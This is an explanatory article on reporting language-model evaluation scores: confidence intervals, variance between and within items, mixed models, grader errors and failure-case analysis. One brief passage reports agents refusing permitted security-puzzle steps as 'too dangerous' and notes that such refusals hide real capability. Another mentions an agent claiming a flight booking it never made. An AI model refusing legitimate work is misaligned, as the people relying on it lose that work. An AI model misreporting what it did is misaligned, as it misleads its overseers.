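# Confidence intervals, LLM judges and failure cases in reports of language-model evaluations

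## Evaluation scores and what a report of them contains

In a language-model evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of questions or tasks, marks the results and publishes the share the model got right. The evaluator may work for a developer, a government institute or a university. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, regulators and other researchers use them to compare models. Readers usually see a single number, such as 83% correct. That number alone doesn't show how much luck could have affected it, whether the marking was sound, or what went wrong in the other 17%.

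### From one question to a score

MMLU, a long-standing benchmark of general knowledge, includes the question "Who discovered the first virus?", which Anthropic's guide *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) uses as an example. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions, called *items*, together with a rule for scoring them. For MMLU, software sends the model each item with four possible answers, and the model replies with a letter. A *grader* compares the letter with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. One attempt by a model at one item is a *run*. The score is the simple average of the ones and zeros, so 83 ones across 100 items make 83%.

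Many newer items are tasks for the model to carry out. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of such tasks, including handling an airline customer's request, repairing a fault in a code repository and reproducing the computations in a research paper. A model doing this work acts as an *agent*, which means it calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads what they return and chooses the next step. The *transcript* is the full record of a run, including its prompts, tool calls, outputs and the grader's decision.

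A grader for an agent also has to check the result of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends by reporting that it has booked a flight. Success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation, so a grader that checks only the final message would pass an agent that had booked nothing.

Researchers have not settled on one set of words for these things.

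| Term | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One question or task | Task, problem, test case |
| Run | One attempt by a model at an item | Trial, rollout, sample |
| Transcript | The full record of a run | Log, trace, trajectory |
| Grader | Whatever assigns the mark | Evaluator, checker, oracle |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of items with a scoring rule | Eval, evaluation suite |

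### Code, people and language models as graders

Code can grade answers when the correct ones have a predictable form. The simplest method is exact match, as with the letter above. For programming tasks, the grader runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the submitted code behaves as it should. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. These graders are fast, cheap and consistent, but they reject correct answers in a form nobody anticipated.

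Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research. The grader penalised an answer of 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. The score rose to 95% after bug fixes and a switch to a less constrained scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Because the scaffold also changed, the increase cannot be attributed to the grading fixes alone.

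Human graders can assess essays, research summaries and customer conversations, where many different answers are acceptable. Evaluators use their grades as the reference for checking other graders. But human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree about subjective qualities such as tone.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades outputs. Its prompt contains the output and a rubric, which is a written description of what counts as success, and it returns a verdict or a score. A judge can grade far more free text than a human team could, but it can give different verdicts on the same output and has biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to check judges closely against human experts.

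### The average as an estimate

A model would get a somewhat different score on another 100 questions of the same kind and difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imagined population of similar questions. The model's average score on the benchmark is then an estimate of its average over that population.

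Luck enters at two points. One is the choice of items. The other is the model's answer, since a model can answer the same item differently on two runs. Miller writes the score on item *i* as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average mark the model would earn over endless runs at that item, and ε_i is the deviation on the run that actually took place. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware and changes in an agent's environment to the sources of such deviations.

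The *standard error* measures how much a score varies by chance with the choice of items. It is the standard deviation of the score over many repetitions of the evaluation, each with fresh items. For items marked only right or wrong, Miller estimates it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share correct and n is the number of items. For 83 correct answers out of 100, this gives √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. Four times as many items would halve it to 1.9 points.

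A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post of July 2026, uses this very example: a model that scores 83% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. (The range reaches further down than up because of the formula behind it.)

The "95%" describes the method that produced the interval. If a thousand evaluators each drew their own 100 items from the same population, tested the same model and computed an interval in the same way, their scores and intervals would differ, but about 950 of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. An evaluator with only one interval cannot tell from the data whether it is one of those 950.

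In the Canadian example, 95% is the chance, before the data are seen, that the interval will contain the model's true accuracy. Once the interval has been computed as 74% to 89%, the true accuracy is either inside it or outside it, so 95% is not the probability that it lies in that range. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this misreading to confusing what an analyst knows before seeing the data with what the analyst knows afterwards. A Bayesian credible interval does give the probability that the true accuracy lies in a particular range, but computing one requires a further assumption about which accuracies were plausible before the test.

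Training does little to prevent this mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, including that the true value has a 95% chance of lying within it. Only about 2% rejected all six, and more experienced respondents did no better. García-Pérez and colleagues later criticised the questionnaire's methodology, so the confusion may be less common than the 2% figure suggests, but other surveys in the review also found high error rates.

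The Canadian post comes close to a second misreading when it describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with different but similar questions. About one repeat in six would fall outside the first 95% interval even if nothing were wrong, because the repeat's score also varies by chance. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large as that of either one, so the 1.96 standard errors on each side of the interval equal only about 1.39 standard errors of the difference. A normally distributed quantity stays within that distance of its mean 83% of the time, the figure that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives for the same situation. (Its match with the score in the example is a coincidence.)

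### Three ways a score can mislead

The 95% also depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. For a benchmark score these include a random choice of items and correct marks, and the second often fails in practice. Chance is therefore only one of three separate ways in which a score can mislead:

- Chance in the sample: a model with a true accuracy of 79% will score 83 or more on roughly one set of 100 items in five.
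- Systematic error in the grader: an LLM judge that counts refusals may misclassify the same kind of answer every time, which pushes the count in one direction.
- Different behaviour behind the same average: a web agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details.

The refusal example comes from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the credit card example from Kapoor and colleagues.

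Grader error can be large even without an LLM judge. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs scored as failures by five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. They found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong, or 15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of these runs, the agent had done the task and the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task itself was broken, for instance because the search engine it relied on was down. The errors were unevenly spread across benchmarks. The grader of WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, while the audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows. The rates for single benchmarks are rough because the samples are so small. The audit covered only failures, so it does not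 show how many runs were wrongly scored as passes.

A confidence interval doesn't account for a judge's marking errors, because the formula treats the marks as correct. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one. A model that gets 92% of items right will then score about 83%. With 100 items, the interval runs from 74% to 89%, which excludes the true 92%. With 10,000 items, it narrows to roughly 82.3% to 83.7%. The larger sample reduces sampling error, but it makes the judge's bias harder to notice because the wrong score now looks very precise. Correcting for the bias requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

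Even accurate grading doesn't show why a model failed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. Grading was simple because the agent either submits the right text or does not, but scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Runs that didn't produce the hidden text were correctly scored zero, but anyone who took the average as a measure of hacking ability would probably have underrated the models. In a safety evaluation, underrating a model is more dangerous than overrating it, because a model that has the skill but refused may comply when the request is worded differently.

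Reading transcripts helps with the second problem as well as the third, since a transcript can show that a rejected answer was right. It doesn't help with the first, because an evaluator could find the cause of all 17 failures in the Canadian example and still not know whether the next 100 items would produce 12 failures or 25.

### Named failure analysis

*Named failure analysis* means reporting specific failure cases alongside the aggregate score, with the cases sorted into defined categories and counted. A *failure case* is a single run that went wrong, described in enough detail for a reader to check it. A *failure category* is a named type of failure with a written definition, so that a second person could sort the same cases and compare the results.

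Dong and colleagues set aside the wrong verdicts and five unclear runs in their audit, which left 122 genuine failures. Where the evidence allowed, they categorized each one by the earliest mistake that caused the run to fail. The largest category, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one case, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". Only nine failures came from choosing the wrong button or the wrong spot on the screen. A developer who saw only the success rate might well have spent months improving click accuracy.

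Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking item by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. This example shows that a failing score can hide good work. It doesn't show how often that happens, because it comes without the number of runs examined or the rule for choosing them. Dubois and colleagues make the general point that exploring transcripts is necessary, but rigorous evidence requires systematic analysis across many of them.

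How the evaluator chose the runs matters as much as the count. Dong and colleagues used a fixed random procedure to draw runs from across benchmarks and agents, so each category's share of their sample is some evidence of its share of the recorded failures they drew from. Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking runs that are likely to have problems, such as those that hit a length limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. This is a good way to discover a category, but its share of a hand-picked set is a poor guide to its share of all runs. Even when the sample is well drawn, labellers can disagree about how to classify the runs. The two language models that first labelled the runs for Dong and colleagues agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts, but only moderately on which category a failure belonged to.

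## What a confidence interval on a benchmark score refers to

A score of 83% on 100 items estimates two quantities. One is the model's average score if the evaluator ran the same 100 items repeatedly. The other is its average score across every item of that kind that someone might have written. The best estimate of both is 83%, but their confidence intervals differ because only the second interval has to allow for luck in which items ended up in the benchmark.

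*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators may choose either quantity but should state which one they mean.

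Most readers of a score want generalized accuracy. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well the assistant will handle the company's own code, which isn't in the benchmark. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) argues that a particular set of questions matters for its own sake only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with a published question list or a group of important unsolved problems.

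### Variance between items and within items

For right-or-wrong marks, the average mark x_i in Miller's formula is simply p_i, the chance that the model gets item i right on a single run. It is 1 for an item the model always solves and 0.5 for one where its success is a coin toss. Two variances (squared standard deviations) describe the results:

- The between-item variance, B, is the variance of p_i across the population of items. It is large when a model finds some items easy and others nearly impossible.
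- The within-item variance, W, is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single mark around p_i. It is large when the model often gets an item right on one run and wrong on the next.

Suppose the evaluator runs each of n items K times and averages all the marks. The average of K independent marks on item i has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K. If the items stay the same, nothing else varies. Averaging over the n items divides the variance by n as well, so for benchmark accuracy

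variance = W / (nK)

For generalized accuracy the items vary too. Each newly drawn item brings its own p_i, which adds B to the variance of that item's average. One item therefore contributes B + W/K, and the average over n items has

variance = (B + W/K) / n

Miller derives the same split. More runs per item shrink the W term in both formulas but don't change B, so only more items can reduce B's contribution.

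Take a benchmark of 200 items with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. When marks are only right or wrong, B + W equals p(1 − p), so these figures fit a model that scores 70%. The standard errors, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

| Quantity | 1 run per item | 10 runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | 0.032 (±6.4 points) | 0.028 (±5.5 points) |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.017 (±3.4 points) | 0.005 (±1.1 points) |

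Ten times as much computation narrows the interval for benchmark accuracy by about two-thirds, but the interval for generalized accuracy by only a seventh. The standard error for generalized accuracy would stay above 0.027 no matter how many times the evaluator reran the same items. If the evaluator instead used the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different items, that standard error would fall to 0.010.

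With one run per item, the standard error for generalized accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.032 here. A common mistake is to keep using this formula after rerunning the items, counting all 2,000 runs as separate items. That gives 0.010, which is far too small for generalized accuracy (0.028) and nearly twice the correct value for benchmark accuracy (0.005).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this matters in practice. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, five times per problem under each of two prompts. To estimate W, they took the share of passes on each problem, p̂_i, and averaged K/(K − 1) × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) over the problems. They then subtracted W/K from the variance of the p̂_i to get B. The calculation needs at least two runs per problem, since a single run can't show whether a model would have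 answered differently the next time. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Reruns added little precision to the estimate of generalized accuracy. An unlimited number would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Miller considers a more favourable case where the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case W is twice B, and unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by about 42%. The benefit depends on the benchmark and on the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.3, and a higher one would probably have raised W. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs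 per item to find out how much reruns would help.

Reruns make more sense when new items are expensive. If writing and checking an item costs c_item and running it once costs c_run, the best number of runs per item under a fixed budget is √(W × c_item / (B × c_run)). In the worked case, if an item costs as much as 100 runs, the best number is about six runs per item.

Setting the temperature to zero removes W but can raise B by the same amount. In Miller's evenly spread case, with true-or-false questions, the model then gives its more likely answer every time, so W falls from 1/6 to zero and B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and reruns can no longer reduce any of it.

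### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 leading models, accessed through the developers' APIs. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU).

NIST compares three ways of computing an interval on GPQA-Diamond. The simple method averages the item results and divides their standard deviation by √n. The second, which NIST calls "regression-free", also averages the item results but uses several runs per item. The third is a generalized linear mixed model. All three gave similar scores. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much wider than necessary, while the regression-free intervals were valid and far narrower. For generalized accuracy, the simple method's intervals were valid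 but the widest, followed by the regression-free intervals and then the mixed model's.

Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose one model scores 70% and another 73% in the 200-item example, with ten runs per item and the same variances. The gap is 3.9 standard errors for benchmark accuracy, so the second model is almost certainly better on these 200 items. For generalized accuracy it is only 0.8 standard errors, and another 200 items could easily reverse the order. (Comparing the two models item by item would usually make the second test more sensitive.)

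The published confidence intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard can mislead readers. The leaderboard ranks agents on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals reflect only reruns of those tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed the results of 17 models. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. Messing's wider intervals, which allow for the choice of both tasks and scaffold, overlapped for all 16 pairs. Because they allow for both, the choice of tasks explains only part of the widening.

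Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why B and W are worth reporting separately. A group of the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. NIST found that results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than results on the fallacies task. Extra runs of each question would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies task than on the table task, which needs more questions.

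### What a mixed model estimates

Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, explain mixed models with the example of chicks from the same clutch, which resemble one another more than chicks from different clutches do. Runs at the same item resemble one another in the same way. The model is "mixed" because it combines *fixed effects*, which describe the particular things under study, with *random effects*, which stand for draws from a larger population. In a benchmark, the language models are usually the fixed effects and the items the random ones. A simple version works like this:

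1. Each language model m gets an ability a_m and each item i an easiness e_i. Together they determine the chance p of a correct answer through ln(p / (1 − p)) = a_m + e_i. The left side, the log-odds, can take any value, so the sum never implies a chance below 0 or above 1.
2. The easiness values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and an unknown standard deviation τ.
3. Software finds the abilities and the τ under which the observed pattern of right and wrong answers is most probable.
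4. Averaging p over the whole distribution of easiness gives generalized accuracy. An ability of 3 and a τ of 5.5 roughly reproduce the worked case above. Such a model would solve an item of average easiness 95% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is only 70% because many items are much harder.
5. The uncertainty in the ability and in τ carries over into the interval.

The fit also estimates each item's difficulty. The software pulls these estimates towards the average, most strongly for items with little data, which makes them more stable. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to the difficulty for the models. People and language models may struggle with different questions, or the labels may have been wrong. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass is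 worth checking for a faulty answer key.

The narrower intervals require stronger assumptions. Runs must be independent once the item and the model are given, which fails if a provider stores an answer and returns it again. Items must be independent draws from one distribution, which fails when several share a source text. The simple version also assumes that an item is equally easy for every language model, so it can't represent a model that is unusually good at chemistry alone. An analyst can add terms for such patterns, but each needs enough data. Harrison and colleagues advise at least five groups for any random effect, so 200 items are enough but three prompt wordings are too few.

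Analysts can check some of this. The usual plots for normally distributed errors don't suit right-or-wrong data, so *Neighborhood-level heterogeneity in childhood morbidity through generalized linear mixed models*, a health study, sorts the observations into bins by predicted value and looks for bins where the average error is too large. Another check is to simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a psychology study, did this because there is no agreed test for whether random effects are normally distributed. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) argues that assuming the wrong shape for the random effects may do little harm, but warns of serious bias when their average depends on a variable in the analysis. An evaluator who studies whether longer questions are harder could run into this bias if the chemistry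 questions happen to be long.

A mixed model can also change what is being estimated without the reader noticing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version developed at the UK AI Security Institute and applies it to results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, on 1,257 coding items (47% correct) and 6,768 reasoning items (84% correct). A plain average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The Bayesian model's overall estimate is roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domains. Both figures are defensible, but they weight the domains differently, so a report that gives either one should state the weighting.

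### Are the items a random sample?

Every formula that contains B treats the items as a random sample from a population, but benchmark makers seldom draw one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. It also found that 55.2% selected at least part of their items to cover a task the makers had defined, which is more careful but still isn't random. The LeetCode problems were the most recent public ones. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, add that there is no single population to sample from, because the relevant mix of questions depends on what the user wants the model for.

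*Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001), a critique of research on criminal justice, makes the general objection that researchers with a convenient set of data often imagine a population from which it could be a random sample. Berk and Freedman argue that such a population exists only by definition, and that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They also show that small departures from independence can greatly increase the true standard error. In one simulation, a mild tendency for each case to follow the one before it raised it from 0.038 to 0.058. *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020) concludes that researchers who can't correct for the way their sample arose should describe their data and leave standard errors out.

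Miller's standard error relies on an imagined population of this kind, the "super-population". Miller supposes it exists in order to study the skill behind the score, and doesn't argue that anyone drew a real benchmark from such a population.

An evaluator who rejects the supposition that the items were drawn from a larger population can still use the interval for benchmark accuracy, because its randomness comes from the model's sampling of answers, which actually happens on every run. The interval does not support conclusions about other items.

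Random sampling also actually occurs when an evaluator runs a random subset of a large benchmark to save money. For a subset of n items out of N, Hirschauer and colleagues multiply the sampling variance by 1 − n/N, the *finite population correction*, which here applies only to the between-item part. In the worked case, running 200 of 1,000 items once each gives a standard error of 0.030. When the subset is the whole benchmark, the between-item part is zero and the formula for benchmark accuracy remains.

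The interval for generalized accuracy can only be interpreted conditionally, as showing how far the score would probably move if the benchmark's makers had independently picked other items with the same spread of difficulty. *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, by Elliott and Valliant, describes modelling a super-population as one alternative when nobody drew a random sample, but the quality of the result then depends on the quality of the model.

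The objection is right about how people build benchmarks, but it is a poor reason to publish only the narrower interval. Anyone who uses a coding benchmark to predict performance on other code is already generalizing, and leaving B out of the formula only hides the uncertainty. It is sensible to give the wider interval, describe the population it assumes and explain how the makers chose the items. The true error may well be larger, because an unrepresentative choice of items adds a bias that no standard error includes. It can be smaller if the makers deliberately balanced the topics.

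### What neither interval covers

Both intervals hold the wording of the prompt fixed. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, using five versions of the prompt for each benchmark and 500 items per combination. One version moved the instruction away from the text that the model had to classify, which lowered the scores of all five main models on both single-sentence benchmarks by between 6.1 and 47.1 points. The largest drop was on AG News, a test of sorting news items by topic, where Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. Sampling error for a score near 75% on 500 items is only about 4 points either way.

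The same move changed scores on the two reasoning benchmarks by at most 6.3 points, but other changes of wording did matter there. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst wordings ranged from 1.4 to 26 points across ten models.

These figures probably overstate the problem for larger models. Messing tried four prompt wordings on MMLU with models served through an API and got accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. But the result depends heavily on which wordings count as fair variants. Messing excluded a fifth, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Karmakar and Chatterjee had a similar problem with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Scores on one benchmark fell below 20%,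 largely because their scoring code looked for the answer in the wrong place.

An evaluator can make the interval account for prompt wording by running several wordings and treating wording as an additional random effect. This adds the variance between wordings, divided by the number of wordings, to the variance of the score. Adding more items doesn't reduce that term. If wordings shift a score with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an evaluation with 20,000 items and a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.010, while the usual formula gives 0.003.

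*Contamination* means that benchmark items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, which raises the model's chance of success on those items. The interval for benchmark accuracy still describes the inflated score correctly, but the interval for generalized accuracy is centred too high, because the tested items are easier for the model than fresh ones. More runs narrow both intervals without moving them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST started an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers to prevent contamination.

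A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark may give the same score every time and still miss much of what its makers set out to measure. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech. A model could score 98% on it, with an interval a fraction of a point wide, and still fail to recognise the slurs that people use to get past moderators.

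## Computing an interval for a single score

An evaluator who runs each item once and marks it right or wrong can use several methods to compute a 95% interval for generalized accuracy from the number of correct answers and the number of items. For 83 correct answers out of 100, the methods give limits that differ by about one percentage point, which rarely matters. For 10 out of 10, two of the most common methods give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that ten questions are enough to establish that the model is always right.

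All the methods below assume that items are independent. When several items share a source text, the formulas need a smaller effective sample size, and the bootstrap has to resample whole groups.

### Four methods

The *normal approximation*, or Wald interval, is the textbook formula. With p̂ for the observed share correct and n for the number of items, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks is roughly normally distributed even when each mark is either 0 or 1. For a score of 83 out of 100, 1.96 standard errors is 7.4 percentage points, so the interval is 75.6% to 90.4%. If items can earn partial credit, the sample variance of the marks replaces p̂(1 − p̂). Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals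 too wide.

The *percentile bootstrap* replaces the formula with computation. It treats the observed marks as a stand-in for the whole population of items:

1. Fix the seed of the random number generator and record it, so that other people can reproduce the interval.
2. Draw n marks at random from the n observed marks, with replacement. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
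3. Compute the score of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 scores.
5. Sort the scores and take the 250th and the 9,750th as the limits.

For a score of 83 out of 100, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 75% to 90%. The random seed matters more when there are fewer resamples. The lower limit is 76% instead of 75% for roughly one seed in three with 1,000 resamples, and for about one in ten with 10,000.

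The *Wilson interval* starts from the candidate values for the true accuracy. It keeps a candidate θ if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, and it computes that standard error from θ instead of from the score:

|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Solving this for θ gives the two limits, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 83 of 100, the limits are 74.5% and 89.1%, which match the Canadian AI Safety Institute's 74% to 89%. The interval extends further below 83% than above it because scores vary more for a model in the middle of the range than for one near the top. A model with a true accuracy of 74.5% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so 83% is just inside the range of scores expected for it. At 89.1%, the standard error is only 3.1 points, so the upper limit is closer to 83%.

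The centre of the Wilson interval is the score the model would have if it answered about four more items and got half of them right. The Agresti-Coull interval applies this idea by adding two right answers and two wrong ones to the data and then using the Wald formula, which here gives 74.3% to 89.2%.

A *Bayesian interval* starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible, called the prior. Under the uniform prior, written Beta(1, 1), every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After s right and f wrong answers, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 83 right answers out of 100, the distribution is Beta(84, 18) and the interval runs from 74.4% to 89.1%.

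Wilson and Bayesian intervals each take one line in SciPy, a standard Python library: `binomtest(83, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` and `beta(84, 18).interval(0.95)`.

| Method | 83 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 75.6% to 90.4% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 75% to 90% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.5% to 89.1% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74.4% to 89.1% | 71.5% to 99.8% |

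### What happens at 10 out of 10

When a model answers ten out of ten items correctly, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the Wald interval shrinks to a point. A model that is right only 80% of the time would get all ten right in about one test in nine, so a score of ten out of ten is far from proof that a model is always right.

The bootstrap also fails here, because it can only resample the observed answers, and all ten were correct. Every resample is ten ones, so all 10,000 scores are 100%. A million resamples would give the same result, because more resamples reduce the noise in the computation without adding any data. For right-or-wrong marks, the bootstrap in effect simulates a model whose true accuracy is exactly p̂. The Wald standard error relies on the same assumption, so the two methods tend to fail together.

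The Wilson interval avoids the problem because it consists of the true accuracies that could plausibly have produced the result. For a perfect score, its lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), which is 72% for 10 items, 84% for 20 and 96% for 100. The same reasoning applies to a safety test with no observed failures.

The Bayesian lower limit depends on the prior when data are this scarce. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to accuracies near 0 and 100% and raises the lower limit from 71.5% to about 78%. For a score of 83 out of 100, the same change moves the limits by less than half a percentage point. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian interval on a small benchmark should therefore name the prior.

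Perfect scores do occur on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) computed intervals for published results on a 20-question test of tool use, in which an agent has to spell out strings with 26 tools that each type one letter. Some of the Wald intervals had no width, and others extended beyond the 0–100% scale. Both faults appeared again on a 15-problem mathematics competition. Even on a 100-item benchmark, every score from 97 to 99 gives a Wald upper limit above 100%.

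### Where the bootstrap is still the natural choice

The bootstrap works the same way for almost any statistic, so it is useful when the standard error has no simple formula. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures how many characters chatbots add beyond a minimal sufficient answer to requests such as "Who wrote 1984?". It uses 304 prompts in three categories. Because a few answers are extremely long, its index is the average of the three categories' median excess lengths.

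The interval came from redrawing the prompts within each category and recomputing the three medians and the index, 1,000 times. The intervals differed greatly in width between models. Kimi K2 scored 44.7 extra characters, plus or minus 4.8, and GLM-4.7 scored 66.3, plus or minus 40.8. The ranking alone, which places them second and fourth of 76 models, doesn't show how uncertain GLM-4.7's score is.

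A reliable interval is harder to get for the F1 score, which summarises how well a classifier identifies the texts in a category. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that belong in the category) and recall (the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags). In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) simulated classifiers for a category that made up 10% of all texts. With 30 to 100 labelled texts, the plain bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, because samples of that size contain on average only three to ten texts from the category, and recall is estimated from those texts alone.

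Anglin's remedy is a *regularized bootstrap*, which adds a few invented observations before resampling. For F1, it adds one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative. Coverage was then 95% or above in almost every condition. For a simple accuracy score, it adds one right answer and one wrong one, which gives an interval of 75% to 100% for a score of 10 out of 10. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% with fewer than 50 items and a true accuracy of 90% or 95%.

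Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for F1. It starts from a uniform prior over the rates of the four combinations of predicted and true label, updates that prior with the data, draws a few thousand sets of rates from the result, and computes F1 for each set. In their simulations, the method's coverage stayed close to the target, while the plain bootstrap's coverage fell below it.

### Coverage in simulations and on real results

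Researchers can measure coverage only when they know the true accuracy, so they simulate evaluations or draw small samples from very large ones. Three recent studies did this for sample sizes typical of small benchmarks.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). At 100 items, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Its coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap coverage was also below 95%, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% at all four sizes.

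This design favours the Bayesian interval, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with accuracies bunched around 17%, 50% or 83%, but kept the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess width shrank quickly as items were added. The Wilson interval also had good results, and this concern doesn't apply to it because it uses no prior.

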